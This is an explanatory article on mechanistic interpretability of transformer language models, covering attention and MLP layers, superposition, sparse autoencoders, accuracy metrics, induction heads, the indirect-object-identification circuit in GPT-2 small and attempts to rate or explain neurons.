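# Can interpretability explain everything a large language model computes? Attention, MLP layers and superposition

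## The parts of a language model and how an explanation of them is scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A program can use it to write essays, answers or computer code by repeatedly picking a piece, appending it to the passage and running the network again. Engineers design the network's layout and its training procedure. Training then sets the weights, which number in the billions in a large model, by adjusting them many times to improve the predictions. Because nobody chose the individual weights, there is no record of what each one is for.

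Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out by studying the computations inside the trained network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. They wrote that the field was still far from most of its goals.

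Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the information held at each word, and they contain most of the weights. Researchers made early progress in understanding attention but very little in understanding the MLP layers. Whether that imbalance still exists depends partly on what counts as an explanation.

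### Tokens and the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test subject, has vectors of 768 numbers and accepts up to 1,024 tokens at once (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). It passes the vectors through 12 blocks with the same layout, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer.

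Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. If h stands for the vectors at the start of a block, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next block. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step, called normalisation, that comes before each layer.) Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities.

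The final vector at any position is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers added to it, so a researcher can ask how much each term contributed to a prediction. The answer is only part of an explanation, because what a later layer adds depends on what earlier layers added.

### Attention routes, MLP layers transform

An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side. Each head has four matrices of its own, here called Q, K, V and O. Take x as the vector at the current position and y as the vector at some position up to and including it. The head multiplies x by Q to get a query and y by K to get a key, and scores the pair by their dot product, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way:

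score(x, y) = (Qx) · (Ky) / √d

Here d is the length of the query. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that very large scores would leave almost no signal for training. The head then applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 at three positions give weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%. Finally the head multiplies each y by V, averages the results using these weights, multiplies the average by O and adds that to the residual stream at the current position.

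*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) groups the four matrices into two pairs, and most later work on attention uses its terms. Q and K appear only together, in the score, and form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. V and O appear only together, as the product OV, and form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. The two circuits can be studied separately. If a head's attention weights on a passage are held fixed, everything else the head does is linear. It applies a fixed linear map to each vector, mixes the results in fixed proportions and adds the mixture at the attending position. Attention routes information in this sense. For example, a head at a verb can put its weight on the subject and bring over the fact that the subject is plural. Holding the weights fixed leaves out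 how they were computed, which is not linear and depends on what earlier layers wrote at both positions.

The MLP layer has a simpler layout:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Vaswani and colleagues used the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and many later models use a similar but smooth function called GELU. Each neuron takes the dot product of x with its row of W₁, adds a constant, and applies σ to get its activation. It then adds its column of W₂, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum over all its neurons, plus b₂. The formula uses only the vector at one position, so an MLP layer cannot move information between words.

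The nonlinear step makes up for that. Suppose one direction in the residual stream has the value 1 when the text is in French and 0 otherwise, and another has the value 1 when the current token is a number and 0 otherwise. A neuron that adds the two values and subtracts 1.5 gets 0.5 when both are 1. In all other cases it gets a negative number, which σ turns into zero. The neuron has computed "a number in a French text", which no linear map could isolate from those two inputs. Each layer has thousands of neurons, which can compute other new properties of this kind or, given a person's name, add facts associated with it.

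The nonlinearity also makes an MLP layer hard to analyse. Elhage and colleagues could multiply matrices through an attention layer once they froze the attention weights, but they couldn't do the same through an MLP layer. The division of labour between the two kinds of layer is only a tendency. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that attention "primarily" routes and combines information across positions, and that MLP layers "often" transform features and retrieve facts.

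### Where the weights are

A block of width 768 usually has 3,072 neurons, four for each dimension of the residual stream. In the standard design, the widths of the heads add up to 768, so the Q matrices of all heads stacked together form one 768 by 768 matrix, and the same is true of K, V and O. That gives 4 × 768 × 768, or 2,359,296 attention weights. The MLP layer has one matrix of 768 by 3,072 and another of 3,072 by 768, which gives 4,718,592 weights. The constants b₁ and b₂ add fewer than 4,000 more. The MLP layer therefore has about two thirds of the block's weights and attention has about one third, at any width, as long as there are four neurons per dimension.

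Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with exactly these dimensions for their experiments in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. By this arithmetic, its four blocks have about 28 million weights, which matches the number they report. The table of token vectors has about 39 million more, which are not included in the two-thirds figure.

In many newer models, attention has a far smaller share of the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.83 billion weights for the larger model, of which 114.71 billion (98%) are in the MLP layers and 0.96 billion are in attention. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each MLP layer consists of many separate MLPs (here 128), and a small routing function picks four of them for each token. The model therefore uses only about 3.6 billion MLP weights to process each token, which is still nearly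 four times the number of attention weights.

The number of weights is a crude measure of how much there is to explain, since a million weights might implement one simple regularity. But it does limit how much an account of attention alone can explain. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this limit is below one third even in a standard model, because many heads read the output of MLP layers, and nobody can fully explain those heads without also explaining the MLP layers.

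### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally, such as "this text is French". Barez and colleagues accept something as a feature only if its activation predicts the presence of the concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Most methods assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and that its strength is how far the activation vector extends in that direction. This assumption has worked well in many cases but has not been proven, and Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of a satisfying definition of a feature among the field's most significant open questions.

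Many neurons don't appear to stand for just one feature. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two or more unrelated things, such as citations and Korean text. No short label describes such a neuron accurately, and a researcher who looks only at the few passages that activate it most may notice one of its uses and miss the others. Attention heads can also be polysemantic.

The leading explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Under this hypothesis, the network can tolerate the overlap because only a few features are active at any moment. If the hypothesis is correct, neurons are the wrong units to label, and researchers need another method to find the right ones.

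The most common such method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a version developed at OpenAI. It computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary, keeps the k largest, sets the others to zero and adds up the corresponding directions. Researchers hope that each entry matches one feature. The sum never equals the original vector exactly, and much of the debate about SAEs is over what the difference contains.

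### Three senses of covering a model

People can mean different things when they say that a method does or does not explain a whole model. One possible requirement is that the explanation covers every head, every neuron or feature, and every layer. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) splits this requirement into structural coverage, where every component has an explanation, and compositional coverage, where every combination of components has one too. A catalogue that labelled all the neurons correctly but left out how they affect one another would have only structural coverage.

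Another sense concerns inputs. Researchers usually study a model on a narrow set of prompts, and an explanation that fits those may fail on others. Barez and colleagues define behavioural coverage as the share of prompts on which intervening on the identified components changes the behaviour by more than some threshold. This measure is useful, but it covers only one behaviour and the prompts that researchers thought to collect, not arbitrary inputs. The range of inputs can change results a lot. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that substituted SAE reconstructions into GPT-2. Performance dropped by 10% with SAEs trained on data from the task and by 40% with SAEs trained on general text.

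An explanation is also scored on its accuracy. It might mention every part of the model and apply to every input, but still be too rough to predict what the model will do.

An explanation can succeed in any of these senses without succeeding in the others. A good account of a single attention head may hold on nearly all text but leave the rest of the model unexplained. A detailed trace of one prompt may cover every layer and still explain little about how the model handles other prompts. Claims that interpretability "scales" often rest on success in one of these senses.

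### Loss, and why a small rise can be a large failure

Researchers usually measure an explanation's accuracy by using it to build a substitute for part of the model, replacing the original part with the substitute, and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. They measure prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss means better prediction, and a loss of 2.71 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 6.7%. Some researchers also report the KL divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities before and after the substitution and detects changes that don't affect the average loss.

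A raw loss is hard to judge, so many papers convert it into a share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the substitute) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

A perfect substitute scores 1, and one no better than removing the part scores 0. This score can mislead because it depends on what counts as removing the part. For example, suppose a substitute raises a model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. If removing the part leaves the model guessing blindly among 50,000 tokens, a loss of about 10.8, the substitute recovers 97%. If removing the part only raises the loss to 3.5, the same substitute recovers 71%. The same increase in loss therefore gets a higher score when the part is more essential to the model.

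Gao and colleagues raised this objection to their own field's usual practice and proposed a different measure, the share of pretraining compute recovered. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on general text, and compute is the amount of calculation used.) The measure is the compute needed to train a language model only as good as the model with the substitute in it, as a share of the compute used to pretrain the original. Bushnaq and colleagues apply it by finding the point in the original model's own training when its loss equaled the loss after substitution. A score of 10% means that the model with the substitute predicts only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through its training.

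Their results show how steep the conversion is. They rewrote each matrix in their small model's attention and MLP layers as a sum of simple pieces, then ran the model with more or fewer of those pieces.

| Version of the model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All simple pieces in place | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
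| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with estimated importance above one half | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

A rise of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to training with nearly a fifth less compute, and a rise of 0.23, or about 8%, to training with seven eighths less. These reductions are large because training has steeply diminishing returns. This model reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training, and the remaining 73% lowered it by only another 0.13.

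The best-known figure of this kind comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The SAE scored well on the older measure, recovering 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero. But GPT-4 with the SAE in place performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, according to the newer measure.

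The SAE replaced the residual stream at one depth, five sixths of the way through GPT-4, though later papers often describe this as replacing one layer. The residual stream there carries the combined output of all the attention and MLP layers below, so the result is not specific to either kind. The SAE replaced only what those layers had produced, not the computation that produced it. An explanation of the whole model would need substitutes at every layer, and the errors of each would feed into the next. In its announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI guessed that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

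A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would still have grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, so a score of 10% does not mean that nine tenths of GPT-4 is unexplained. None of these scores measures a share of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues note that comparisons between models are also loose, because they assume that both models used their training about equally efficiently. Even so, compute recovered seems to us the more informative of the two scores for a question about whole models. People most want to explain what a large model can do that a smaller one cannot, and an explanation can score 98.2% on the other measure and still miss those abilities.

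An accuracy score means little without a count of the pieces used. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store a separate entry for every activation it was given and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything. Researchers therefore report accuracy together with sparsity, the number of features or pieces active at a time, and prefer the method that reaches the same loss with fewer.

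### Ablation and written descriptions

Other scores test a claim about particular parts, such as the claim that a certain group of heads produces a certain behaviour. These tests use ablation, which means running the model with some activations set to zero or to an average value. Barez and colleagues give formulas for necessity, the fraction of performance lost when the group is ablated, and sufficiency, the fraction that remains when everything else is ablated. Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of questions right, 30% with the group ablated and 72% with only the group intact. The group's necessity is then (90 − 30)/90, or about 0.67, and its sufficiency is 72/90, or 0.8.

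Both scores can mislead. Networks often contain backup parts, so a group of parts can perform a computation in the intact model and still score low on necessity because others take over when it is removed. Ablation also puts the network into states that did not occur in training, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that two parts can push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Ablating both then changes nothing, so the usual test would pass an explanation that omits them, even though ablating either one alone would change the output. They therefore require an explanation to hold when the supposedly irrelevant parts are removed in any combination, which is a much stricter test.

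A substitute can match the model closely even if no person understands its features, and OpenAI said that many of its GPT-4 features were still hard to interpret. Descriptions in words are therefore scored separately. Someone, now usually another language model, reads passages where a neuron or feature is active and writes a description of it. A second reader, given only the description, predicts the activation on new passages. The score measures how closely the predictions match the actual activations.

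Gao and colleagues found a weakness in an early version of this test. One feature was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of the word "stop" scored highly because it caught all the true cases and the test gave too little weight to the false ones. Measuring recall and precision separately reveals this fault. Recall is the share of the feature's real activations that the description catches, and precision is the share of the description's predictions that are right. The description "stop" has high recall but low precision. In the same study, an automatic method that writes descriptions as short word patterns reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one feature, but a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05 for another. Gao and colleagues expected over-broad descriptions to become a worse problem as dictionaries grow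 and features become more specific.

Even a description with perfect precision and recall covers only what activates a feature. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that a description also include how the feature affects the rest of the network.

### The question

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". They had found induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, but little as clear among the neurons. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way into the network, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Elhage and colleagues thought the clearest way forward would require neurons they could interpret individually, and they had found few.

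The evidence on that judgement has changed, though much of the field still repeats it. Barez and colleagues cite recent findings that suggest the wide hidden layer of an MLP is easier to interpret as it stands than its reputation implies. It is also unclear how well explanations of attention would score on the tests now applied to MLP layers, since explaining what some heads copy falls far short of replacing all the heads with only a small increase in loss. We still need to find out whether one half of the model really is better understood than the other when both face the same tests, and whether whichever half is less well understood can be brought up to the level of the other.

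## Small models analysed by hand: why attention was understood first

The belief that attention is the better-understood half of a language model goes back to a few studies from 2021 to 2023. The models were small even for their time, and researchers analysed them largely by hand, multiplying weight matrices together, looking at attention patterns and switching parts off to see what stopped working. The details still matter because they show what people meant by understanding attention, and why the same approach made almost no progress on MLP layers.

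### Taking the MLP layers out

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They also left out constants and normalisation, which they regarded as minor simplifications. They did not consider removing the MLP layers minor, and called their lack of progress on those layers "a major weakness of our work".

The output of such a model is exactly equal to a sum of simple terms. Let tᵢ stand for the token at position i, E for the matrix that converts a token into its starting vector, and U for the matrix that converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A model with no layers at all has these scores at position i:

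scores(i) = U E tᵢ

It can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Now add one layer of heads. Let A₁(i, j) be the weight a head puts on position j when it attends from position i, and let OV₁ be the matrix of its OV circuit. Then

scores(i) = U E tᵢ + Σ A₁(i, j) · U OV₁ E tⱼ

where the sum runs over all the heads and all positions up to i. Each term is a path from one token in the text to the output. The first path runs straight along the residual stream, and each of the others passes through one head.

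The product U OV₁ E is a table that gives, for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, how much attending to one raises or lowers the score of the other as the next token. A second table, from the QK circuit, gives the attention score for every pair. Elhage and colleagues could read simple rules off the two tables. For example, if "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in", raise the score of "mind". The tables also accounted for some of the models' mistakes. A head that raises the score of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay", because the token it attends to affects the output in the same way whatever the current token is. In one of these models, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning they raised the score of whatever token they attended to.

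Elhage and colleagues were guarded about whether this amounted to full understanding. They thought they understood the model as one understands a giant linear regression, with no mystery left about the algorithm but far too much detail for anyone to keep in mind. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries.

### Two layers and the induction head

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads read a residual stream to which the first layer has already added its output. After the first layer, the vector at position k is E tₖ + Σ A₁(k, j) · OV₁ E tⱼ. Substituting this into the formula for the second layer and multiplying out gives four groups of paths:

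scores(i) = U E tᵢ

+ Σ A₁(i, j) · U OV₁ E tⱼ

+ Σ A₂(i, j) · U OV₂ E tⱼ

+ Σ A₂(i, k) A₁(k, j) · U OV₂ OV₁ E tⱼ

The second and third lines contain the paths through a single head in the first or second layer. On the last line, a first-layer head moves information from position j to position k, and a second-layer head moves it on to position i. With 12 heads in each layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 kinds of path. Elhage and colleagues measured how much each group mattered by fixing the attention patterns at their recorded values and rerunning the model with the longer paths cut off. In their model, the two-head paths contributed little, and the single heads of the second layer mattered most.

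The expansion grows exponentially with the number of layers. At each layer a path can skip the heads or go through any one of them. Even a modest attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads would therefore have 13¹², or about 23 trillion, kinds of path, which is too many for anyone to read.

Depth also affects the attention scores. A second-layer head calculates its queries and keys from vectors that contain the first layer's output as well as the tokens, so what one head writes can determine where another attends. This makes the induction head possible. Consider the text "plum seven rope plum". Knowing English doesn't help predict the next word, but "seven" followed "plum" last time, so it is a sensible guess. Two heads can produce that guess as follows.

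1. A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2 it reads "plum" from position 1 and adds OV₁ E t₁ to the residual stream. Position 2 now holds its own token, "seven", and also, in other directions, a record that the token before it was "plum". In the same way, position 3 gets a record of "seven" and position 4 a record of "rope".
2. At position 4, a second-layer head computes its query from the current token, "plum". Its keys come from the records written in step 1, so the score for position j depends on (Q E t₄) · (K OV₁ E tⱼ₋₁). The score is large when the token before position j matches the current one, which is true only at position 2. If position 2 gets a score of 6 and the other three get 0, the softmax puts about 99% of the weight on position 2.
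3. The second head's OV circuit reads the token at position 2 and raises its score as the next token. The model predicts "seven".

A one-layer model can't do this, because when its heads compute their scores, position 2 holds nothing about the token before it. Elhage and colleagues checked the account by feeding the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which is very unlike ordinary text. The heads still attended where the theory predicted. The weights also fit the account, since the matrices that should match a token with itself or copy it had mostly positive eigenvalues, as matching and copying require. After publication, Chris Olah, one of the team, reported that a software bug had distorted the diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the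 model was a little more complicated than the derivation.

Showing what induction heads do in larger models was harder. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training. Analysing weights was too complicated in large models with MLP layers, so the paper defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the current one last time, and raises that token's score. In every model with more than one layer, these heads appeared early in training, during the same short period in which the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability known as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most of this ability. They had strong causal evidence in small attention-only models,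 where removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Their evidence that the heads accounted for most of it in large models with MLP layers was mainly correlational.

Later theoretical work confirmed that the basic mechanism is simple. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in a simplified transformer, on a minimal version of the task, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head. But the attention pattern alone is weak evidence of what a head does. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model whose training ignored its performance on tokens that induction could predict. Heads with the attention pattern typical of induction became weaker but did not disappear.

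### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one complete behaviour of a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. In the task, indirect object identification, the model must finish a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The model scored the correct name higher than the other name in 99.3% of cases. Their main measure was the difference between the two scores, which averaged 3.56.

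A short rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together do roughly this and divided them into seven kinds.

| Kind of head | Where it attends | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | A record of "John" at the next position |
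| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John" |
| Induction | From the second "John" to the word after the first | The same position, found by another route |
| S-inhibition | From the end of the sentence to the second "John" | A signal that turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | From the end of the sentence to "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |
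| Negative name mover | From the end of the sentence to the names | A lower score for the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Varies | A higher score for "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Attention patterns alone would not have established this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that earlier researchers had treated attention weights as explanations in themselves, until experiments in 2019 showed that very different patterns could produce the same prediction and that some heads with high weights could have hardly any effect. Interpretability researchers therefore turned to interventions.

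Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, an intervention that works backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with what the same head produced when the sentence had three unrelated names. If the score difference fell a lot, the head had been directly helping to produce the answer. This identified three name movers in the last few layers, which on average put 59% of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues also tested these heads' OV circuits on names in general. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries, found the four S-inhibition heads, and went back another step from those.

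The S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John" to some extent, but mostly the position where it first appeared, which was hard to anticipate from the rule. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position signal coming from the duplicate-token and induction heads, they got at least 88% of the drop in score difference that they got by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but left the position alone, they got less than 8% of that drop.

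To test the whole explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on the three-name sentences. The remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the score difference. This doesn't show that the list of heads is complete, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's score. Yet removing the three name movers from the full model lowered the difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. They therefore added a stricter test. If a circuit contains everything that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have about the same effect on both. This held when they removed heads at random or one kind at a time. But when they searched for the worst cases, the circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09, out of an original score difference of 3.56.

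The explanation did make a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues repeated the correct name by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name, John, above Mary 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Inserting another mention of "John" did not have this effect. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

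They left the MLP layers unchanged in all the main experiments. In a preliminary check, the model still did the task well after they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed completely when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. The 87% therefore measures how well 26 heads do with every MLP layer still in place. The result concerns how information moves between words, and some of the work happens elsewhere in the model and remains unexplained.

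### Why the approach fails at a neuron

Adding one MLP layer to a one-layer model is enough to break the path expansion. Elhage and colleagues could still write down exactly what reaches the neurons:

input(i) = W₁ E tᵢ + Σ A₁(i, j) · W₁ OV₁ E tⱼ

This is the earlier formula with W₁, the first matrix of the MLP layer, in place of U. The output side is also simple in such a small model, because the matrix product U W₂ gives each neuron's effect on the scores. The difficulty is the nonlinear function σ between W₁ and W₂. Suppose one path contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −3, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Separately, the paths would produce activations of 2 and 0, but together they produce 0. The first path's effect depends on what all the other paths contribute, so the sum no longer splits into parts that a researcher can study one by one.

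Attention is nonlinear too, but Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by holding the attention patterns fixed. In principle, researchers could also make an MLP layer linear by recording which neurons are on for a given text and holding those settings fixed. But a layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, so they would have 3,072 sets of on-off settings to explain for every 12 attention patterns. Attention patterns are also easier to interpret, because each weight refers to a particular word in the text, while a researcher has to compare many texts to work out what a neuron's activation means.

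Freezing the attention patterns does not explain why a head attends where it does. The induction head was a fortunate case because its QK circuit, which determines where it attends, was also simple.

Elhage and colleagues had expected neurons to be easier to understand than this. The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately, which should make features more likely to line up with individual neurons, and there are four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. If each neuron had stood for one thing, they could have studied how earlier parts of the model activate it and how it affects later parts, as they had in image models. Few of the neurons they examined were that clear. The same group later tried a different activation function, softmax linear units, to make neurons easier to interpret.

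### How neurons scored in 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand" and wanted to compare its neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They sampled passages evenly from weak activations to strong ones so that a polysemantic neuron's other uses would show up. Earlier ratings had relied mostly on the passages that activated a neuron most strongly. One of the researchers then scored neurons and features without knowing which were which.

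The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not come up with even a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, out of a maximum that *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) gives as 14. These scores are good evidence that the model's neurons were hard to read, but the sample was small (162 neurons and features in total), there was one rater, and a model with only 512 neurons may be unusual. Cammarata now thinks most neurons in much larger models are readable.

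In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI tried to rate neurons on a far larger scale. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then scored each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activations. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. Cammarata, who started the project, writes that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's "most generous measure".

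That figure partly reflects the method. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores rose when researchers used a more capable model or had GPT-4 look for counterexamples and revise its explanations. A neuron with a low score might have had a clear function that GPT-4 missed.

The high scores were unreliable too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored 0.8 or more and tested them on new sentences. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the examples its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron. The original score used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random, so it could easily miss such errors. For example, an explanation might say that a neuron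 responds to "2000" and "2001" when it responds only to "2000". The explanation could still get a perfect score, because random passages rarely contain "2001".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as the explanations implied. They gave it prompts like "The year after Y is", replaced the activation of a neuron supposedly about years with its value for a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way. This was a demanding test for a single neuron, since many neurons may represent the year together and changing one might not be enough to change the answer.

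Some neurons did seem readable. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from over 100 known features, such as "this is Python code", and searched for neurons that predicted them in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to be dedicated to a single feature, but many neurons in the early layers responded to large collections of unrelated phrases. This method can show that readable neurons exist, but not how common they are.

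### A lookup table nobody could read

The most determined attempt to explain MLP layers by hand was *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), which studied how a model recalls facts. The researchers gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The study examined how the model gets from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball", when neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport.

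Nanda and colleagues made good progress on the parts around the MLP layers. When an athlete's name is two tokens long, two early attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers then process the combination, after which a simple linear readout at that position gives the sport. When the researchers removed nearly everything else from the early part of the model, it still got the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. They still had to explain what the neurons in the five MLP layers do, and each layer has about 10,000 of them.

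One hypothesis was that individual neurons detect an athlete's full name and directly add the athlete's sport. To test it, Nanda and colleagues measured how much more a neuron responds to "Michael Jordan" than its responses to other Michaels and other Jordans would predict. The neurons that contributed directly to the answer already showed this extra response in their inputs, before their own nonlinear step. Earlier neurons must therefore have combined the names to some extent, so the hypothesis was wrong.

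Nanda and colleagues also considered a two-stage process, in which the first few MLP layers convert each full name into an essentially arbitrary code and the later ones look up the sport for each code. If the model worked this way, a linear classifier should be unable to read the sport from the intermediate layers. Instead, the classifier's accuracy improved steadily through those layers, which ruled out a clean separation into two stages. The researchers suspected that a weaker version of the idea was partly true, but they could neither prove nor refute it.

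Nanda and colleagues gave up after six or seven months of full-time work in total. They came to suspect that the mechanism might be impossible to interpret, because knowing one athlete's sport is almost no help in predicting another's. Memorising a list requires no meaningful steps between the name and the answer, whereas a model that follows a rule has to represent the rule's intermediate steps somewhere, and a researcher can look for them. Nanda and colleagues recommended treating these layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use the output. They were more confident that they had failed to solve the problem than that it was hopeless, and they noted that 1,500 facts were few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons they were trying to explain.

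### Choosing the tasks and the heads

This failure makes it harder to compare attention with MLP layers. The best-known successes with attention involved copying and picking out a name, which short rules can describe. The most thorough attempt on MLP layers involved memorised facts, which have no such rule. Attention may therefore seem easier to understand partly because the tasks were different. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since most neurons also did badly in ratings that had nothing to do with factual recall.

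Researchers openly chose tasks that looked tractable. Wang and colleagues picked indirect object identification partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". It remains a standard test case for similar reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways and earlier studies are available for comparison. These are good reasons for choosing an experiment, but success on tasks chosen this way is weak evidence of how often a model's behaviour has an explanation of this kind. When Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the two names, and they expected the mechanism there to be more complex.

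The narrow prompts also limit what one can say about a single head. Heads that copy the next token of a repeated sequence appear in the indirect object circuit too, where their output mainly signals a position. Someone who had seen only one of these tasks would have described the heads incorrectly, or at least incompletely. Later experiments have found other heads with several functions.

Researchers also selected heads and neurons in different ways. OpenAI scored every neuron in its model, including thousands that may hardly matter for any given behaviour. Wang and colleagues searched 144 heads for the ones that mattered most on one type of sentence, and explained those. Elhage and colleagues looked at every head in their one-layer models, but those models had no MLP layers. None of these studies took a random sample of heads from a complete language model, described each one and tested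 the descriptions on ordinary text, which is roughly the test that descriptions of most neurons failed in 2023.

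## Theory and toy models: how much computation can share the same neurons

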